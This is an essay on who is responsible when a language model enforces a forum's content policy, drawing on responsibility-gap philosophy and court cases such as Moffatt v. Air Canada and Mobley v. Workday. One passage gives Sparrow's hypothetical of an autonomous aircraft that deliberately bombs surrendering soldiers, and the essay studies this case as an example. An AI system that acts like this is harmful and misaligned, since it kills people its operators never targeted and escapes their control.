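The most detailed account of how much understanding and control authorship requires comes from a debate about weapons that select their own targets. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet for people to control it in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. It adapts both from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own.

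The tracking condition requires the system to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to vary with the truth. In the forum's case, the model should return "violates" if a post demeans believers, and would not have done so if the post had not demeaned them, across a good range of possible posts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but was found to be detecting the snow behind most of the wolves.

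The forum's owners can test whether their model relies on irrelevant cues. If they mean to protect believers but not beliefs, they can remove the line about the queue and leave the loyalty card, the church and the nine confessions in place. The verdict should change to "does not violate". Next they can remove the religious vocabulary but keep the sneer, perhaps by writing that people who kneel on Sundays will sign anything. The verdict should then be "violates". They should also test changes to the policy. If they decide that mild teasing of believers is fine and amend the policy to allow it, the model should stop flagging the original post. If it still flags the post, it is applying something other than the owners' standard.

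A system can satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition by tracking the reasons of designers or legislators instead of its user's. This makes the condition too weak to establish authorship. A model that accurately applied its provider's idea of contempt could be under meaningful human control even though the forum had authored none of its verdicts, so a defender of the authorship view must also require that the reasons be the forum's. The condition also does not require the reasons to be good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets it, and so would a forum with a bigoted rule and a model that applied the rule accurately.

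The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. A single owner could meet both parts if she has compared several hundred verdicts with her own, knows that the model misses sarcasm in long threads, and expects members to blame her when it does. She doesn't have to see the mock press release before the software deletes it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the idea that control always requires a person close to the act in time and space, so their test is a fair one for the authorship view.

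The condition is still easy to fail. They describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for its use, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so there is a gap. The forum would have the same gap if the provider's engineers knew that the model handles irony badly but left it to customers to check, while the owners took every complaint seriously but believed that the model understood irony as well as they did. The forum would not have met the condition, even though each group had behaved decently.

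### What courts have decided

Courts have quickly rejected the suggestion that a system is responsible for its own output. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal did so, for example, in the small claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

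Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the company was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, warned lawyers that this was a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis, so it carries little weight as precedent.

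*Mobley v. Workday* is a much larger case, and it concerns a supplier of software that employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed his main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). At that stage she had to take his allegations as true.

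Lin distinguished Workday's product from a spreadsheet. An employer who uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and rejects everyone over forty has made the decision, and the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, takes part in deciding who advances rather than applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way". Lin found nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating to software from delegating to a person.

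Lin also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyers. A vendor sells a tool knowing that it will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. If the law did not cover the vendor, Lin reasoned, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Her example also counts against a crude version of the authorship view, because the employers chose the tool and acted on its results, but the vendor alone set the standard.

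Workday relies on something close to the authorship view. A spokesperson said its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. That may not help the company, because Lin ruled in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that Mobley's theory covers software that only scores or ranks applicants and leaves rejections to employers. The order let applicants over forty join the age claim. In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law and the federal ban on disability discrimination to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

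On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and not to let the other claims proceed as a class action. Workday argued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. At least one state, Connecticut, has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

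### Why liability does not show authorship

These rulings give little support to the authorship view, because courts assign liability to compensate people, to make companies careful and to stop companies from escaping the law by delegating. If a delivery driver runs a red light on the job, his employer may have to pay, but that doesn't imply that the employer approves of running red lights.

An organization can be liable for output that does not reflect its own judgment. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada had to pay for a chatbot's statement that contradicted the airline's policy. In *Mobley*, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination for lack of specific allegations but kept the disparate impact claims, which require no intent. Workday could therefore lose over a pattern of rejections that nobody involved chose or would endorse. Conversely, the forum may be the author of a deletion without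 being legally liable for it.

An organization also cannot become the author of a judgment merely by accepting liability for its consequences. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents or an agreement transfers liability for what they do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that such a transfer can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Without those grounds, the agreement only determines who pays compensation.

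### Choosing a tool and making its judgments

Critics can accept most of this and still deny that the organization is the author. A newspaper editor who hires a film critic and prints her review may have to apologize for it, but the judgment that the film is dull is hers. Likewise, the forum's owners chose the model, but the model classified the line about the queue as demeaning.

The objection depends on how much the tool contributes. A doctor who defines a fever as 38 degrees or more can claim every verdict a nurse reads off a thermometer, because the threshold settles each case. "Demean" has no threshold, so someone or something has to judge whether the word applies in each case, and the forum's owners didn't. Lin draws much the same distinction between the spreadsheet and Workday's software.

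A defender can reply that this objection would also apply to human moderators. When a moderator deletes the post, the owners do not judge the line about the queue either. If her verdict can still be the forum's, then authorship does not require the owners to judge the case themselves.

The critic replies that the moderator made a judgment, which the forum can adopt as its own, whereas the model made none. The first of the defender's two answers is that List's conditions for agency concern what a system does, not what it is made of, and he suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence. If a group can have a view that none of its members holds, it is unclear why every part of the process that forms the view must be a person. This answer will not persuade anyone who thinks that a value judgment requires someone who cares about the value.

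The defender's other answer, which is more modest but stronger, relies on the testing and correction the owners did before the post arrived. An editor who has sent reviews back for years, until the critic writes what the paper would defend, can fairly call the reviews the paper's own. The owners can likewise claim the classifier's verdicts as their own when posts resemble those they have considered, but that claim is much weaker for a kind of joke none of them has ever discussed.

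The forum's owners could estimate how many of the verdicts they can claim as their own by giving the same policy to a second model of similar quality. Suppose 50 of 1,000 verdicts change, and the owners would have been equally happy to defend either set. Then the choice of model decided those 50 cases, not the forum's standard. The owners have a stronger claim to the other 950, although the two models may also agree because their training was similar.

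A defender of this view can still say that the forum left those 50 cases to the model's discretion, as legislators leave hard cases to officials. But officials can be asked how they used their discretion. If the owners never considered the cases and the model cannot answer for its decisions, it is unclear who can answer for them.

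## The view that no one is fully responsible

Some philosophers think nobody can fully answer for certain things machines do. Matthias argued this in *The responsibility gap* (2004) about machines that keep learning while they operate, such as lifts and robots. Sparrow made a similar argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) about weapons that choose their own targets. Neither was writing about rules or value judgments, so the argument needs some adapting before it applies to a forum's deletions.

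### The original argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Some machines do things that nobody controls or could have foreseen.
3. Those machines cannot be responsible themselves.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible for it.

Matthias bases the first premise on how people treat ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, which gives the operator control over it and therefore responsibility for it. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Society then bears the loss and doesn't look for someone to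 blame.

To support the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Better engineering could not have removed all such errors either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for machines they could not sufficiently control.

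Sparrow argues more fully for the third premise. In his example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He stipulates that nothing malfunctioned and that the aircraft had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He argues that the programmers aren't responsible, because they no more control what the aircraft has learned to do than parents control their grown-up children. He thinks the commander isn't responsible either, because the orders influenced the aircraft's choice without determining it. Nor does he think the machine is responsible, because people can hold something responsible only if they can punish it, and they can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that would move others to sympathy. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but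 understand too little to be responsible for what they do.

Matthias concludes that morality and law will have to adapt, because he thinks society cannot do without learning machines. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. But he was arguing about future weapons, and accepted that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

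### Rebuilding it for a model that applies a policy

The forum's model differs from the lift in two ways that weaken the argument. It does not learn from the posts it judges, because its weights stay the same until somebody retrains or replaces it. The software also receives each verdict before it deletes anything, so the owners could have a person review the verdict first. Matthias rejects this remedy for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, because nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. The forum's owners can have some verdicts checked more easily than the clinic could, even if they cannot have them all checked.

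The argument from opacity still applies. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. Matthias points out that one has to give it test cases to find out how it behaves. The forum can test it on thousands of old posts, but not on posts its members have yet to write. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which concerns lonely people who turn to chatbots for advice, adds that nobody involved controls what a language model produces in a particular situation, so everyone can blame the complexity of the system.

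In the forum's case, the second premise is therefore that nobody could foresee how the model would apply the policy to a particular post, and that nobody interpreted the policy for that post. If the verdict is wrong and the model cannot be responsible for it, then no one is fully responsible.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that people can justly assign and the larger amount that strong intuitions call for. One of his examples, taken from Philip Pettit, is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual whose fault was serious enough for an appropriate penalty. So there can be a gap, with no one fully responsible, even when several people deserve some blame. There is no gap when a storm destroys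 a house despite every precaution, because nobody reasonably expects to find a culprit.

Da Silva also discusses a test by Johannes Himmelreich that separates machines from storms. On this test, there is a responsibility gap if something with only minimal agency does a thing for which no one is responsible, but for which a person would be responsible if they had done it. A wrong deletion easily meets the last condition, since a moderator who deleted a harmless joke after skimming it would owe its author an explanation and probably an apology. Whether no one is responsible for a model's wrong deletion depends on what the people around the model could have known and done.

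### Who could have prevented a wrong deletion

Suppose the model returns "violates" for the mock press release about the loyalty card, and the software deletes it. The author appeals. A reviewer employed by the forum sees the post, the label and the model's rationale, and upholds the deletion after forty seconds. A month later the owners read the post, find it affectionate, and agree that it didn't break their rule.

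The policy writer could have foreseen that members would post satire and that the word "demean" leaves unclear how to treat it, even if she could not have foreseen a joke about a free tenth sin. She could have added a sentence permitting affectionate teasing, with one example of a permitted joke and one of a prohibited joke. If she did this and the model failed to apply the sentence, she bears little responsibility for the result.

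The owners and their engineers could have changed the most. They chose the model, decided that posts it labelled "violates" would be deleted, and could have had a person review all religious satire first. They could also have known how the model handles satire in general, though not what it would do with this post. If they tested it on 200 satirical posts and found no mistakes, they had some reason to trust it with the next one. If they did no testing, their ignorance does not excuse them, since Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, holds that ignorance excuses officials only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

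The provider knew how it had trained the model, and may have known that the model often takes irony literally. It could have retrained the model or warned its customers. But it had seen neither the forum's rule nor the post, and a change that suited this forum might have made the model too lenient for a children's site. Sparrow argues that manufacturers who disclose a weapon's limitations pass responsibility for the resulting errors to those who deploy it. By the same reasoning, a provider that warned the forum about irony has done much of what it should have done. A provider that hid the problem, or replaced the model without telling anyone, may be more to blame than the owners.

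Only the reviewer had both the post in front of her and the power to restore it, and she didn't need to predict anything. If she had plenty of time, read the post carefully and misjudged it, there is no responsibility gap, because the mistake was hers. It is harder to hold her fully responsible if she had 600 appeals to clear that day and a rationale on her screen that described the line about the queue as "contemptuous of believers". Sparrow raises the same difficulty about fighter pilots who fire on an aircraft because a computer has marked it as hostile. They make the last decision but rely on an earlier one that they have no time to check.

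It makes little sense to blame the model that produced the label. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that people can judge a language model's outputs by moral norms, for example as unfair, without the model being a proper subject of moral responsibility. The owners could switch the model off, but on Sparrow's account this would not punish it, and the author would have no reason to feel vindicated.

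Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, does see a case for holding the machine responsible. The paper starts from the fact that speakers commit themselves to the truth of their statements and owe this to the particular people they address. A friend who wrongly says that the bank is open on Sunday owes an apology or an excuse. People can hardly make sense of a conversation with a chatbot without treating its statements the same way, so the chatbot seems to owe the apology. Löhr concludes that people must either broaden their notion of responsibility or accept that chatbots do not really speak. The forum can avoid this choice more easily than the maker of a chatbot companion, because its notices go out in its own name. When it tells an author that her post demeaned people for their religion, the forum commits itself to the truth of that statement, and somebody there must be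 able to honour the commitment.

Almost everyone in this story could have done something to prevent the deletion. A case in which nobody is to blame would require that the policy covered satire, the provider disclosed what it knew, the owners tested thoroughly, and no reviewer saw the post.

### Many hands

If all of them were a little careless, the forum faces what Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them.

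Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in 1996. She and her co-authors return to it in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), where it is one of four barriers to accountability. The others are the developers' excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' freedom to own software without being liable for it. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* illustrates many hands with a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine had two serious software errors, a failed microswitch and fewer safety features than earlier versions, so everyone who had worked on it could tell themselves that their own part was small.

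In the problem of many hands, responsibility for the whole harm is spread among many people and is hard for outsiders to trace. In a responsibility gap, some of the responsibility that the harm seems to warrant belongs to nobody. An investigator with complete records and unlimited time could solve the first problem by listing what each person did wrong, but in a responsibility gap even a complete list would not account for the whole harm.

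A responsibility gap can occur when many people contribute to a harm. Thompson thinks that the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis can exceed what the individuals involved are reasonably responsible for, even after one adds up all their faults. But Da Silva points out that a gap can arise even in a vote among three people, such as the forum's owners, when each of them opposes the result that their majority findings imply.

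Confusing the two problems gives careless people an excuse. The policy writer, the owners and the provider can each say that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, although each skipped a precaution. Thompson makes a related point about officials who say that someone else would have done the same thing in their place. If that excuse worked for one official, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for something that several people did.

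### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that participants in the debate have conflated at least four problems, each with its own causes.

| Gap | What is missing | In the forum's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Everyone has a good excuse for the deletion |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to one another | Nobody can tell the author why her joke was contemptuous |
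| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | None, unless a public body runs the forum |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | The engineers think only about speed and cost |

Culpability is the closest of the earlier terms to accountability, and "moral accountability", despite its name, is the closest to answerability. Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability.

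Normative classification threatens moral accountability most. A self-driving car that hits a cyclist has not passed judgment on her. She may want to know what went wrong, but she mainly needs treatment, compensation and perhaps somebody to blame. The woman who wrote the press release has lost very little if the forum restores her post. But the forum has told her that she treated people with contempt, and she can reasonably ask what was contemptuous about her joke.

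Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the problem with a doctor who uses a diagnostic system and cannot explain the diagnosis to her patient. A further test or the course of the illness may still show whether the diagnosis was right, but no later event will show whether the line about the queue demeaned anyone. The only support for a verdict on that line is reasons that somebody is prepared to defend. A model can supply a rationale in seconds, but the rationale doesn't become anyone's reason until a person has considered it and agrees with it.

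The cancelled humanities grants fit this pattern. The court held the government to account, which left little gap in culpability, but Fox defended only a few of ChatGPT's verdicts in his testimony. The cuts are also a matter of public accountability because a government body made them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems move discretion from the officials who deal with individual citizens to technical staff whose work the public seldom sees. In the grants case, Fox exercised much of that discretion in how he worded his question.

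A gap in active responsibility is dangerous mainly because it leads to the other responsibility gaps. If the owners and the provider each leave it to the other to check how the model handles irony, everyone has an excuse when the model misreads it.

Da Silva doubts that these four problems belong together, because solving one may not help solve another. A victim might get a better explanation, for instance, and still have nobody to blame. This is a fair criticism of the list, but it doesn't make the lack of explanations a lesser problem. Da Silva accepts that a gap can be a lack of anyone who could properly explain or apologize, as well as a lack of anyone to blame.

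### One unforeseeable error and a known error rate

How well the argument works depends on the kind of error. Consider two cases, with invented numbers.

In the first, the owners have tested their model on thousands of ordinary notices, many of them from churches, without finding a mistake. The provider knows of no weakness in this area. A member posts the times of the Easter services, the model returns "violates", and the software deletes the notice. Several people miss the sunrise service. The owners restore the post within hours, but nobody finds out what caused the verdict.

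The argument is strongest here because the people involved took reasonable care. None of them could have foreseen that a timetable would be classified as contempt, so blaming the owners would mean blaming them for bad luck.

One might object that the people involved knew every model makes mistakes. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) supports this objection with an old case from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Someone was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline near a heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline in its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted the rat, but this did not reduce liability, because gasoline near a flame is an obvious danger. On this view, if erratic behaviour is a known risk of a model, the form it takes doesn't affect responsibility.

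This is a good argument for making the forum pay for any damage, but a weaker one for blame. The gasoline posed a specific danger, and the rat was only an unusual way for it to come about. Knowing that a model might make some mistake is much vaguer. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, point out that a traveller knows she might be mugged, but is not responsible for the mugging if she takes due care. The owners should still apologize and restore the notice. Some philosophers would call the deletion an accident and deny that it leaves a gap in responsibility.

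In the second case, the owners' tests show that the model wrongly deletes 4 percent of the satirical posts about religion that it should leave up. Members write about 10,000 such posts a year, so the owners can expect to delete about 400 of them wrongly. They decide that human review would cost too much, and switch the model on.

The owners don't know which 400 posts they will lose, but they know almost for certain that they will lose some. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion among the first 100 posts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. The owners could also prevent these errors by leaving satire alone or hiring somebody to read it. So they have both foresight and control, although neither extends to individual posts. That meets Thompson's standard for responsibility, under which an executive need not have foreseen a subordinate's particular mistake,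 as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

Sparrow accepts the same principle for artillery. An officer who orders long-range fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow does not extend this to fully autonomous weapons, because they choose their targets, and in his example the aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers on purpose. A classifier that misreads 4 percent of satire is much more like the artillery, because its users can measure its error rate and decide whether to accept it.

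Matthias anticipates this reply and rejects it. Even if 97 percent of lifts perform almost perfectly, he writes, that does not guarantee against errors and is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that the percentage does not show which lift will fail. But the forum's owners are responsible for choosing to run the model at a known error rate, and they did not need to know which posts it would misclassify to make that choice.

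In his cancer example, Matthias thinks that the programmer is not responsible for false alarms if everyone knew the machine's limitations beforehand, because society has decided that its benefits outweigh the risks. This reasoning is harder to apply to the forum's owners, because the people who write satire there took part in no such decision. The clinic's patients might also get no diagnosis at all without the machine, whereas the forum could have left the posts up.

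The owners may still have a good defence. If human moderators would have wrongly deleted 6 percent of the same posts, the model spares about 200 people a year. That would be a reason not to blame the owners, but the remaining deletions still would not be accidents. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke draw a comparison with an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues but is still responsible for any wrong she commits. Meta is in a similar position, since it measures how often its removals are mistaken and cites its models' lower error rate as a reason for using them.

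Part of the argument still holds here. If one of the 400 authors asks why the forum called her joke contemptuous, the owners can tell her that they expected some mistakes and considered them acceptable. That explains why they use the model, but not why her joke was judged contemptuous. So the owners are accountable for the deletion but cannot explain the verdict. They can fix this by reading her post. If all 400 authors appealed, the owners would have to read about eight posts a week, plus the appeals from people whose posts did break the rule.

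Errors can also move from the first kind to the second. Once the owners know about the Easter notice, they can no longer call a similar deletion unforeseeable. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) makes this point about lawyers who submit court cases invented by a language model. They cannot defend themselves by calling the model a black box, because fabrication is now a foreseeable engineering risk. A forum busy enough to need a classifier will soon have enough mistakes to measure, and most of its errors will then be of the second kind. Owners who never measure them have no better excuse than owners who measure them and keep using the classifier.

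## The view that there is no responsibility gap

Owners who know their classifier's error rate and keep it running have few excuses. Critics of the gap argument think the same is true of almost everyone who deploys an unpredictable machine. Some say these people had enough control to be responsible. Others say responsibility doesn't require as much control as the gap argument assumes, or that nothing is missing when nobody deserves blame. A few accept that gaps exist but doubt that they are bad in any special way. Most of these critics can offer something to the woman whose mock press release the forum deleted, though often not what she asked for.

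### Control over the decision to deploy

A premise of the gap argument is that nobody had enough control over what the machine did. Himmelreich (2019) rejects this premise for autonomous weapons, arguing that commanders control whether such weapons inflict harm and that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

The forum's owners are in a similar position. They connected the label "violates" to the delete function, and they could disconnect it at any time. They therefore controlled whether the model's classification of the line about the queue would have any effect, even though they did not control the classification itself.

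Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that people can decide to use a machine that nobody fully understands and still insist that somebody answer for what it does. Following Mark Bovens, she treats accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct, and others may question it, judge it and impose consequences. Job descriptions, professional codes, laws and customs create the expectations on both sides. Engineers, for example, answer to the public partly because their codes of conduct led the public to expect it. Whether a responsibility gap opens therefore depends on human choices, not on how complicated the machine is. The forum could announce that a named moderator answers for every automated deletion without anyone understanding the model's weights.

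Johnson accepts that a responsibility gap could arise, because people might one day agree to machines for which nobody is accountable. But she says this would happen because somebody had successfully pushed for it. A forum whose rules make automated decisions final has already taken a step in that direction.

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that everyday ideas about responsibility are robust enough to apply to new technology. On their view, people who knowingly take a risk can be held responsible for taking it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, adds that unpredictability increases developers' duties. Because developers often can't predict exactly what a system will decide, they have to think harder than other designers about what might go wrong.

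Gong (2025), in the journal Ethics and Information Technology, argues that when nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, responsibility should go mainly to those who deliberately did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit from it. Gong holds that every apparent gap contains at least one such person. The forum's owners fit the description because they chose to do without human review and saved the wages. It seems right that the reviewer with 600 appeals to clear does not.

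Gong's rule is harder to apply to a volunteer who installs the model to protect other members from abuse. She gave up control but expected little for herself, except perhaps some free time. If free time doesn't count as a benefit, there may be nobody to hold responsible under the rule, and the gap would remain. If it does count, the benefit condition excludes hardly anyone who decides to automate a task.

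A defender of the gap argument can reply that responsibility for running a risk isn't responsibility for everything that follows. In Sparrow's example, the commander sent the aircraft, which then chose to bomb soldiers who had surrendered. Matthias would add that a society can always arrange for somebody to take the blame, but that the arrangement may be unjust. This reply has some force for the Easter notice, but much less for the satire that the owners expected to delete wrongly.

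So the critics are right that somebody is usually to blame. But the owners can control the delete function without anyone at the forum having thought about the author's joke.

### Whether anything is missing

Daniel Tigard argues against the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes the argument as a dilemma. If the machine's conduct can be traced to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for responsibility either, then the demand that somebody be responsible was ill-founded, so there is still no gap.

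Tigard also thinks that existing practices are flexible enough to cover some machines. People hold one another to account partly by correcting bad behaviour and checking that it improves, and they can do something similar with an AI system. Suppose the owners respond to the author's complaint by adding her press release to the prompt as an example of a permitted joke, and the model then stops flagging similar jokes. That is a good result, and better than some human moderators would manage, but the owners have handled her complaint much as they would a report of a broken link.

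The other part of Tigard's argument works well for storms, since a homeowner who demands a culprit for the wind is making a mistake. The author's case is different because the forum accused her, so her demand for reasons is legitimate whether or not she can find somebody to blame.

Other critics say that the apparent gap is only a familiar difficulty in working out who did what. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem reduces either to many hands or to collective agency. The difficulty in looking for responsible individuals is that there are many of them, and giving up on individuals means accepting, as List does, that a group can be responsible.

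*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes not knowing who is responsible from no one being responsible. A pedestrian who steps in chewing gum may never find out who dropped it, but whoever did is responsible. The chapter lists the failings of several people in the ferry disaster that Da Silva uses as an example of a gap, including a crew member who had gone to sleep with the doors open. It concludes that the only difficulty was working out each person's share of the responsibility. Much of its disagreement with Da Silva is about how to use the word "gap".

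The distinction still matters in practice, because better records can help identify an unknown culprit. The forum could log who wrote the rule, which version of the model ran, what the prompt contained and how long the reviewer spent on the appeal. The author could then find out who contributed to the deletion. But if none of those people had formed a view of her joke, the log would only confirm that they hadn't.

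### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further than the other critics and argues that AI produces too much responsibility. He is concerned with answerability, and his argument runs as follows:

1. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused it, or helped to cause it, and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.
2. She can meet this condition without having been at fault.
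3. When an AI system does harm, many people have usually helped to cause it.
4. Many of them also had a duty to guard against such harm.
5. So many people are answerable for it.

This view depends mostly on its claim about fault. Kiener defends the claim with an example from Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child without being at fault, since he kept to every rule and could not have foreseen the accident. Even so, it would be callous of him to say that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened, and he owes them a reply that explains the care he took.

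To explain why, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason persists even when someone fails to act on it. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologize. Similarly, once an accident has happened, the driver's duty to guard against accidents becomes a duty to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. If he refuses, he shows them disrespect, which harms them again. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, but "not a knockdown argument".

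Kiener then uses an example to show how the responsibility multiplies. Carol writes software that speeds up a car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because sharing responsibility with more people doesn't reduce each person's responsibility. The size of somebody's contribution may affect how pressing her duty to answer is, or whom the victim should approach first, but not whether she has to answer.

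At the forum, the policy writer, the owners, the provider and the reviewer all meet this condition, since each contributed to the deletion and had a duty to guard against such mistakes. Kiener's theory also excludes people whose work made no difference. Suppose an engineer had written a keyword filter that would have deleted the press release because it contained the word "confessions" if the model had let it through. Since the filter never acted, the engineer would not be answerable for this deletion.

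Kiener says that when so many people are answerable, questioning all of them is impractical, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He thinks this problem is easier to work on than a responsibility gap, because it calls for a fair and workable way of getting answers.

Gap theorists can object that Kiener has changed the subject, because they were worried about blame. He replies that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. It isn't clear to him why anyone would need blame once a fair practice of answering is in place, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This is a reasonable challenge to Matthias and Sparrow, who say more about why blame is missing than about what it would achieve. Relatives of the dead may still feel that an explanation from a blameless person is not enough.

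Value judgments raise a bigger difficulty about the content of the answer. Kiener allows the lorry driver a short answer, such as "I did my best, but I failed". That may be all the driver can honestly say, and the parents may need to hear it. But nobody has told the parents that their child deserved what happened. The person who wrote the press release, by contrast, wants the forum to defend or withdraw a claim about her, and a sincere account of how carefully the engineers worked does neither.

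David Shoemaker's stricter notion of answerability is closer to what she wants. On his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, so the lorry driver isn't answerable for the accident. Kiener drops that condition, which is why he finds so many people answerable. All four contributors to the deletion could acknowledge their part and assure the author that they meant no disrespect, but she still wouldn't have a reason for the verdict.

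Kiener's proposal can nevertheless help to supply one. Everyone can see the harm after a crash, but the forum has to read a deleted post to find out whether the deletion wronged the author or correctly applied the forum's rule. If members have a right to an answer and the forum takes that right seriously, somebody will have to judge the post, though only after the software has deleted it and only if the author complains.

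### Taking responsibility by declaration

One way to avoid singling people out unfairly is for somebody to volunteer. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for whatever autonomous military robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility because the person accepts it before anyone knows what the robots will do.

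People probably can't take on blame just by announcing that they accept it. Blame normally implies that a person did something wrong without a good excuse, so whether an officer deserves it depends on whether she took reasonable care, not on whether she volunteered for it.

Answerability is a better candidate, since people can create duties for themselves by speaking, as they do when they promise something. Kiener and David Enoch have both argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaration. The main objection is that a declaration can't create responsibility where there was none. Kiener now replies that it doesn't have to, because many of the people involved were already answerable. When one of them volunteers to answer, she gives others permission to question her in particular, so singling her out is no longer unjust.

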